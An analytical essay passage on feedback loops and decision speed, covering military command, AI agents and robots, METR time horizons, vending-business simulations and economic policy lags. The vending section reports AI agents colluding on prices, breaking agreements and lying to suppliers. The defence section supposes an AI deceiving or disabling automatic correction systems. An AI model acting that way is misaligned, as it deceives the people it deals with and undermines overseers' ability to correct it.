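as long as the cycle is shorter than the time between moves. Otherwise the chance is zero. An attacker who looks again immediately after each shot can get several chances before the gun moves.

| Attacker's cycle | Chance that one shot hits | Chance of at least one hit before the gun moves, with repeated shots |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0% | 0% |
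| 35 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 33% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 100% |

Cutting the decision cycle from 60 minutes to 35 achieves nothing, but cutting it further, to 20, makes a large difference. A one-hour cycle works as well as a five-minute one against a bridge, because the bridge does not move.

The gun's crew can respond by moving after 8 minutes at each site, so that an attacker with a 10-minute cycle always misses. But the gun can't fire while it is moving, so the attacker's speed reduces the gun's fire even if no shell hits it. If each move takes 5 minutes, a gun that spends 30 minutes at each site can fire 86% of the time, and one that spends 8 minutes can fire only 62%.

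A slow attacker can also aim at where the gun will be. If the crew visits the same sites in the same order, an attacker who has noticed the pattern can hit the gun even with a 60-minute cycle. The Marine manual therefore tells commanders to avoid set patterns. If the crew instead picks its next site by lot from ten prepared sites, including the current one, an attacker with a 60-minute cycle has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right site. Greater intelligence cannot improve those odds, as Barak noted about an opponent's random choices, but an attacker with enough ammunition can shell all ten sites at once.

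### How good is the evidence?

The best-known evidence for Boyd's theory comes from the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters supposedly shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every F-86 lost. This was surprising because the MiG could climb and accelerate faster. Boyd argued that the F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilots a better view and its hydraulic controls let them change manoeuvre more quickly, so they went through the loop faster.

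Robinson, who had accepted the ten-to-one ratio in an earlier book, now rejects it. Recent estimates range from 5.8 to 1 down to 1.1 to 1. One of them gives the F-86 an advantage of only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, but 9 to 1 against all other MiG pilots. Since the aircraft were much the same in both cases, the difference probably came mainly from training and experience. Some MiGs also crashed after going into spins at very high speed, and American pilots caught others taking off or landing. These figures undermine the explanation based on canopies and controls, but are less damaging to Boyd's later theory, which counts experience as part of orientation.

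Pilots can also win in the air without fast decision cycles. Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* contrasts Boyd with Erich Hartmann, the German pilot credited with the most aerial victories in history. Hartmann avoided dogfights, preferring to surprise an opponent and then leave. A pilot who shoots before his opponent knows there is a fight doesn't need to make decisions faster than the opponent does.

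The theory's vagueness also makes it hard to test. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) calls the loop a sound theory of winning and losing, but says it overemphasises speed because it leaves out planning and delays within the system. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer developed a version that includes the delays.

*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) turns the idea into equations. It treats each decision-maker as the hand of a clock that turns at its own natural speed. Colleagues and enemies influence one another's speed, and each side tries to stay a set fraction of a turn ahead of the other. Further equations describe losses in combat. The model defines "being ahead" precisely, but we would need data from real battles to know whether being ahead wins them.

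Boyd's historical cases are mostly victories that he chose because they fitted his theory. One of the better cases is the fall of France in 1940. The French supreme commander's headquarters had no radio, and French orders often reached the front after German tanks had moved on. But the Germans also surprised the French by attacking through the Ardennes, so speed was only part of the reason Germany won.

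Statistical evidence is scarce and disputed. In the 1970s the historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that, man for man, German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted about 50% more casualties on the British and Americans than they suffered. Admirers of mission command often credit it with part of this advantage. Critics replied that Dupuy's sample included too many elite German divisions. His figures also cannot separate the effect of delegation from that of training. Germany still lost the war. Good decisions by junior officers could not make up for a strategy that set it against the Soviet Union and the United States at the same time.

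### When initiative goes wrong

In September 1914 Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the German First Army, received orders to follow the neighbouring Second Army and protect its flank. Kluck's army was already ahead of the Second, and he pressed on across the Marne because he thought this served the purpose of the orders, which was to drive the French away from Paris. When French troops attacked from the direction of Paris, Kluck turned to face them and opened a gap of about 50 km between his army and the Second. British and French forces advanced into the gap, and the Germans retreated.

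Kluck knew the intent and acted on it quickly, but did not know enough about the enemy near Paris. The supreme commander, Moltke's nephew, was far away in Luxembourg with poor communications and often learned of such moves too late to correct them. Delegation had let each army decide faster, but nobody had a timely view of all the armies together. The Marine manual accepts that delegation also requires sound judgement at every level, whereas a centralised force needs only one competent commander, at least in theory.

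Armies also find mission command hard to practise in peacetime. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders said mandatory training left junior leaders too few chances to lead. Students at the U.S. Army War College identified excessive bureaucracy at home bases as another obstacle, according to the college's journal War Room. Officers who need permission for small things in peacetime may be slow to act on their own in war.

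### Ukraine and AI command aids

The war in Ukraine has made the example of the moving gun realistic. According to press reports in 2022, Ukrainian software called GIS Arta, which passes targets to suitable guns nearby, cut the time between sighting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to one. Ignoring the shells' flight time, this would raise the chance of hitting a gun that moves every 30 minutes from 33% to 97%. But such wartime claims are hard to check, and crews can respond by moving sooner, hiding or setting out decoys.

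Drones have also made it much harder to move unseen. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* reports that the US Army revised its main operations manual in March 2025, adding examples from Ukraine and an instruction to "protect against constant observation". The Army now applies feedback to the doctrine itself by giving soldiers new drones first and then revising the doctrine according to what they learn.

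Video that shows a target also lets a general watch a single squad. The Marine manual warns that information technology tempts commanders to control subordinates too closely, which slows them down. Jamming, by contrast, forces a unit that loses contact with headquarters to decide for itself.

AI could weaken one reason for delegating, because passing decisions up to a headquarters takes less time if it can process reports almost at once, though people on the spot may still know things that no sensor reports. A 2024 study from Georgetown University reported that an American corps using an AI system called Maven could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure staff and output, so they do not show whether the system chose the right targets or would help win a war against an enemy that was jamming and deceiving it.

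### When both sides steer

A defender with a fast feedback loop can defeat a much cleverer attacker who relies on small interventions. Suppose an attacker finds a push of size 0.01 whose effect doubles every 10 minutes, such as a rumour that spreads through an army. If nobody intervened, the effect would exceed 10 after 100 minutes. But if the defender checks every 10 minutes and cancels any effect larger than 0.05, the effect never exceeds 0.08. The defender doesn't have to know who started the rumour or foresee where it would lead.

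The attacker's long forecast is now useless, because it assumed that nobody would interfere. The attacker can start another rumour, but has to keep observing and pushing for as long as the defender keeps correcting. The defender can make this harder by choosing at random where to look and how to respond, because the attacker then cannot reliably plan around the defender's reactions. This supports the sceptics' reply that humans can steer too.

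A faster or better-informed attacker can, however, disrupt the defender's feedback loop itself, as Boyd recommended. Suppose the defender can cancel only effects of up to 1. If the attacker blinds the defender for 50 minutes after a check that found an effect of 0.04, the effect grows to 1.28, which is too large for the defender to cancel. An attacker who can create one such gap does not need to stay faster or better informed the rest of the time.

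Weaker interference can also help the attacker. *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption* observes that doubt and uncertainty slow an opponent's orientation and worsen decisions, even if the opponent never panics. For example, a false report might lead the defender to check every later report twice, which could double the defender's cycle time.

Defenders can keep spare sensors and separate lines of communication in case the main ones fail. They can also tell units in advance what to do if they lose contact with headquarters, and the need to act without such contact is one of the strongest arguments for mission command. Against an AI that acts within seconds, people would have to leave many corrections to automatic systems, which the AI could try to deceive or disable. A tighter feedback loop therefore protects the defender only as long as its sensors, communications and means of response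 keep working.

### Escalation through speed

When both sides act quickly, a conflict can escalate before anyone with the authority to stop it understands what is happening. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one that is 20% stronger. After 30 responses, the latest action is about 240 times as strong as the first. At one response a day this takes a month, which gives leaders time to talk, but at one a minute it takes half an hour. A leader who needs half an hour to respond has the same problem as a person balancing a short stick, because the deviation grows too large during the delay.

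Speed alone doesn't cause escalation. If each response were 20% weaker than the action before it, the conflict would die out, and faster exchanges would end it sooner. Speed is dangerous because people may misjudge how their own forces or their opponent's will respond, and fast exchanges leave them no time to correct the mistake.

Automatic systems can react to one another very quickly, as they did in financial markets on 6 May 2010. A widely traded future on American shares fell by more than 5% in under five minutes as trading programs sold to one another and many buyers withdrew. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in it for five seconds, and its price began to recover.

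In September 1983, a slow human decision may have prevented a nuclear war. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. An automatic system that passed on every alert as genuine would have responded faster but wrongly. Human review doesn't guarantee the right decision, however, since another officer might have believed the warning.

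AI advisers might also choose stronger responses than people would. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date and the game was simple, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would behave in a real crisis.

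In the market, a single exchange could stop every trader at once. Nobody can halt two armies that way, and a side that slows down alone gives the other an advantage. But rivals can agree beforehand to keep some decisions slow. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement did not cover the cyberattacks or drone strikes that could lead to one.

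## Replanning in AI agents and robots

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and it completes the task about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the longest task it can complete with probability s is

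steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, although a test of single steps would hardly show the difference.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that any error makes the whole task fail. Agents that can recover from errors do better than the formula predicts, and agents whose mistakes lead to more mistakes do worse.

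### Learning to recover

Many robots learn by imitating an expert. They observe the world at every step, so they have feedback, but they may not have learned how to use it. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the examples rarely show how to recover from one. After a mistake, the robot is in a situation the examples didn't cover, where it is likely to make another.

Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice once in 10,000 steps and then stays lost for the rest of the task. On average, it spends half a step lost in a 100-step task and 48 steps lost in a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore increases the time lost nearly a hundredfold. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that imitation adds at most T² × ε to the total penalty for mistakes over T steps, where ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and for some tasks the added penalty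 does grow with the square of the length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduced this growth by training the learner on its own mistakes. Their method, DAgger, has four steps:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
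4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about u × T × ε. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task length T.

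Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, training on more laps by a human expert did not help, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the agent trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

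The method depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the expert does no better than one that only copies. If a mistake can't be undone, knowing what the expert would do afterward doesn't help.

### Why robots act without looking

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are large, and a robot may need new commands much faster than the model can produce them. The model therefore predicts a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. As *SmolVLA* (2025) explains, the robot typically carries out the whole chunk as an open-loop plan before the model receives another observation.

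Chunks also make movements more coherent. Suppose people demonstrating a task sometimes reach around a cup on the left and sometimes on the right. A model that chooses a new action at every step may switch between the two routes and hit the cup, while a model that commits to a chunk is more likely to stay on one side. Chunking also reduces the number of decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound.

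In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length in simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, or two seconds of movement, and fell slightly with longer chunks. The same year, another group found that carrying out eight actions before replanning worked best in most of its tasks. Replanning after every action was not the best policy in either study, and the best chunk length depends on the robot and the task.

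The drawback is slower reactions. Suppose a robot performs 50 actions a second and its model takes 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk. The table shows how long the robot takes to respond to an unexpected event. The last column shows how much an error would grow in the longest of these times if the robot were balancing the 1 m stick from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Average response | Longest response | Growth of an error |
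|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to compute, then carry out 50 actions | 0.65 s | 1.2 s | 43-fold |
| Compute while moving, new chunk every 10 actions | 0.20 s | 0.3 s | 2.6-fold |
| Compute while moving, new chunk every 5 actions | 0.15 s | 0.2 s | 1.9-fold |

If a robot computes its next chunk while moving, it will have moved by the time the chunk is ready, and its surroundings may have changed. The new chunk may also go right around the cup when the old one was going left, which makes the arm jerk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that such jumps between chunks also occur when the robot stops to compute, but are worse when it keeps moving.

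*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced a remedy called real-time chunking. In the example, the robot will carry out five more actions from the old chunk while the model computes, so real-time chunking treats those five as fixed and has the model generate the rest of the new chunk as a continuation of them. In tests on 12 simulated and six real tasks, this let robots do precise jobs, such as lighting a match, despite considerable delays.

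A later version trains the model to continue from fixed actions, instead of imposing them while the robot is running. The mobile robot described in *Pixel* (2026) uses this version. The model runs on an onboard laptop, and a separate loop keeps sending targets to the system that controls the robot's body, so a slow computation doesn't interrupt them.

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) argues that most real-time methods had concentrated on smoothness and neglected reaction speed, and reports large improvements in reaction speed on real robots. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) identifies another problem. If the demonstrators' choices depended on something the robot can no longer see, real-time chunking can leave the robot with a narrower range of actions than the original model had. The paper proposes training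 the fast controller to reproduce the original model's full range.

These robots carry out part of each plan and then replace it, much as in model predictive control. All of these methods still require predicting what will happen while the model computes.

### Planning first or acting in turns

A language-model agent can write a complete plan and then follow it, or take one action, read the result and decide what to do next. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and compared it with the same model reasoning from memory alone.

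When the model used ReAct to look things up as it went along, it was right 60.9% of the time on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% from memory. On questions that required several facts, it scored 27.4% with ReAct and 29.4% from memory. In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts accounted for more than half of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, such as repeating the same steps.

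A year later, Binfeng Xu and colleagues had a model plan all its searches before making any of them. On the same kind of question, this method was slightly more accurate than ReAct and used about a fifth as much text. Planning first can work well when a task has few steps and the result of one step rarely changes what the next should be.

Planning every step in advance works badly when the results of one step determine the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so nobody can write out the whole plan beforehand. The models in these early comparisons are also long out of date, and many agents now draft a plan, act on it and revise it as results come in.

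### When an agent reads its own mistakes

An agent that works in turns usually reads a record of what it has already done, including its errors. Sinha and colleagues tested how reading this record affects later steps. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so any failure had to come from execution.

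All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with records containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did better with long records, and the largest were almost perfect when the record was correct, but they still made more mistakes when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues patterns in the preceding text, including patterns of mistakes. They found the same effect in more realistic tests,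 such as online shopping. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully remove it.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The leading models of late 2026 also reason before they answer, so they probably resist the effect too. But a model keeping a running total can calculate each step without trusting its earlier work, while an agent in the middle of a large software project has to build on code it wrote days ago.

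Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula for compounding errors, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini one in 540. High accuracy can replace outside feedback for thousands of steps when nothing unexpected happens, but most real tasks are less predictable.

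### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent works for eight hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If that is right, the agents have become better at using feedback to correct their course.

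Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data as they stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
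| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The last column bears on a theory that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is called a constant hazard, and it gives the agent's success rate a half-life:

chance of success = ½^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

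An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)). Ord found that the theory fitted METR's early data fairly well. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures.

All the models in the table fall well below 0.32. Under a constant hazard, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete 93% of 70-minute tasks, but its estimated success rate is 80%. Given their 50% horizons, these agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply, and METR's fitted curves imply that they fail less often on very long ones.

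This could mean that an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next, perhaps because it corrects its mistakes. But differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model can't do some of the tasks at every length, its success rate falls slowly with length whether or not it corrects its mistakes. The figures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

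The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard per human minute can't be exactly constant if many of those minutes add no difficulty.

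METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for this table. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

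### Tests and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Real work often has neither. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result.

Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In a November 2026 OpenAI report, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Because software can usually be tested, the coding failures show that a checkable result does not ensure success.

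Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. One extrapolation put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33.

Part of this gap may exist because some of the real tasks were impossible to complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. The 26.7-hour figure is also extrapolated from general capability scores rather than measured by METR. Even so, the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume an agent with a week-long horizon on tests could do a week of ordinary research alone.

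### Running a business for a year

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep adjusting its actions over months. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, supplier negotiations and disruptions. The score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run. It can remember only a small part of these messages at once, so it has to keep notes.

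Models often failed to stay on task in the original 2025 version. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. One agent decided to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up. Models commonly made a mistake about the state of the business, such as wrongly assuming that goods had arrived, and then made things worse by acting on it.

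Later models stay on task for longer but still make poor commercial decisions. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too readily. It once paid one that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda at $2.40 each. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Andon Labs has also had models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same street for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though this is hard to compare with scores from solo runs because the models were competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*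 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

A real shop has been harder to run. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes a small business that Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude manage. The business was not profitable at first because of accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. Results improved after the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles. They made these changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

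A vending business is well suited to feedback control because sales come in every day and one bad order rarely ruins the owner. The simulations therefore show that agents can sustain a feedback loop for thousands of steps, but not that they could run a business whose investments take years to pay off.

### Work that is hard to check

There is less evidence about tasks whose results are slow or hard to judge, and most of it is less favourable to AI agents. Some comes from METR's November update, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

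Training may explain part of this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so it works best where a computer can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which agents carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

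This leaves open whether agents can learn to judge such work. There have been few tests, human graders can be wrong, and a model may gain some judgement from tasks that are easy to check.

An agent can also get faster feedback by pursuing a substitute for the real goal, such as this month's sales instead of customers' long-term loyalty. It then has the same problem as the thermostat with a faulty thermometer, because good control keeps the substitute on target even when the agent is missing the real goal. In the vending competition, the score was the bank balance, with no deduction for the lies Claude Opus 5 told suppliers.

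## When feedback comes too late: irreversible, slow and one-time decisions

Feedback control works only if an agent survives its mistakes, learns of them in time and can act again. A driver can steer back after drifting out of a lane, but not after going over a cliff. If any of these three conditions is missing, the agent has to predict something about the outcome before it acts.

| Situation | Example | What the agent must foresee | How far ahead |
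|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse the loss | A species dies out | Which actions could cause the loss | From the last chance to stop until the loss |
| The signal comes after the damage is committed | Seas keep rising after warming stops | The full effect of actions already taken | As long as the effect takes to appear |
| There is only one attempt | A spacecraft lands on a new planet | Whether the plan will work in untried conditions | To the end of any stretch without corrections |

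### Corrections that arrive late

Governments try to soften recessions by cutting taxes or interest rates. Recognising a recession takes them months, and the measures take more months to work. *The three lags on monetary policy* quotes the economist Milton Friedman: "Leaning today against next year's wind is hardly an easy task". He thought a measure might take effect after half a year or two years.

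Friedman (1966), in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, an essay first published in French in 1951 and in English in 1953, worked out when such measures do more good than harm. Suppose national income would fluctuate around its trend with a standard deviation of σ₁ if the government did nothing, and the effects of its policy fluctuate with a standard deviation of σ₂. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the variance of actual income is

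σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Policy reduces the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which requires

ρ < −σ₂ ÷ (2σ₁)

A policy as large as the original fluctuations therefore helps only if its correlation with them, ρ, is below −0.5. The best size is −ρ times the original fluctuations, which leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variance.

| Correlation | Variance left by a full-size policy | Best size | Variance left at the best size |
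|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 20% | 90% | 19% |
| −0.7 | 60% | 70% | 51% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| −0.3 | 140% | 30% | 91% |

A correlation of −0.7 would be a good record for an economic forecaster, but half the variance would remain and the typical swing would shrink by only 29%.

The condition also limits how late a correction can be. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular four-year wave, and the correction has the right shape but comes late. A full-size correction stops helping once it is eight months late, a sixth of the cycle. At a year late, its correlation with the wave is zero, and a correction of any size fails to help. Real business cycles are too irregular for a government to avoid this by acting early on a fixed schedule, so it has to forecast the economy as far ahead as its measures take to work.

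Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, were more hopeful. In their models, long lags are a reason to use policy more vigorously, and weak feedback always makes the economy steadier than no response, provided that shortfalls tend to persist. Suppose 80% of any shortfall in output and 80% of a policy's direct effect carry over to the next period. Their best rule responds to a shortfall of 1 with a stimulus that would eventually raise output by 20 if the government kept it up, followed one period later by a squeeze of 16. This lowers the variance of output from 2.78 times the variance of new shocks to 1 times, the lowest possible value.

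The rule works because policy in this model starts to take effect in the period when the government adopts it, and the government knows the lags exactly. If measures had no effect for the first two periods, no rule could bring the variance below 2.05 (1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴). When Cooper and Fischer let the lags vary at random, the best policy became less vigorous. Their result is compatible with Friedman's, because his formula takes the correlation as given and their models show how high it can be under favourable conditions.

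Friedman recommended that the money supply grow at a constant rate. Forder and Monnery (2019) write in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* that he played down the formal analysis when he argued for such rules and relied on a more ad hoc empirical case.

### Orders already on the way

People handle delays badly even when they know about them. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied this with the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own order, which takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5, but only the retailer sees this.

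Eleven teams averaged $2,028 in costs. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204 using the same limited information. The true minimum was too hard to calculate and may be even lower. Customers only doubled their orders, from four cases to eight, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32.

Sterman estimated that the players took into account, on average, only 34% of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived. One factory manager ordered two thirds of the missing stock in each of three consecutive weeks before any of it came, and later had 69 cases that nobody wanted.

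Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch the demand, they drew large waves, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. He disagrees, because even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores pending orders from ordering too much. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) supports his view. Croson and Donohue told all their players how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still grew along the chain.

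The players needed a record of their own past actions more than a forecast of customer demand. Software can easily keep such a record, so an AI system should do well at this game. Real markets are harder. Sterman doubts that individual managers forget what they have ordered, but points out that firms often cannot see what their competitors have on order. If ten developers each respond to the same office shortage, the city may get ten times as much new space as it needs, even if each developer keeps a perfect record of its own orders.

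### Damage that is already committed

Sea level responds to warming over centuries. If carbon dioxide emissions fell to net zero, the air would more or less stop warming within decades, but the deep ocean would keep warming and expanding, and the ice sheets would keep melting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2 °C.

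As a rough illustration, suppose the warming so far commits the sea to an eventual rise of 2.5 metres, and each year the sea rises by one five-hundredth of the remaining distance. After 50 years it has risen 24 cm, less than a tenth of the total. A government that waits for a rise of 50 cm before it cuts emissions will wait 112 years, and another 2 metres of rise will still be to come.

A government that wants to limit the rise therefore needs a forecast that reaches centuries ahead. Some forecasting at that range is possible because the eventual level depends on heat and ice rather than on the chaotic details of the weather, though the wide range for 2 °C shows how uncertain the ice is. Coastal towns can still adapt by raising their walls in steps, as in the adaptive pathways on the Thames, but nobody can gradually reverse the rise itself.

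### Losses that nobody can learn from

Engineers can learn how often a pump fails by watching pumps fail, but a species cannot learn its risk of extinction this way because it dies out only once. Even a long record of survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 61%, and if the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is 95%, so surviving 50 years favours the lower estimate by odds of only 1.6 to 1. Some philosophers think even this overstates the evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

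People can learn from smaller failures with the same causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the better-managed dangers, although their worst accidents are rare and hard to calculate. Engineers built in several layers of protection, so most failures stop well short of disaster, and operators track these minor failures closely. This approach works only for dangers that cause small failures as well as large ones.

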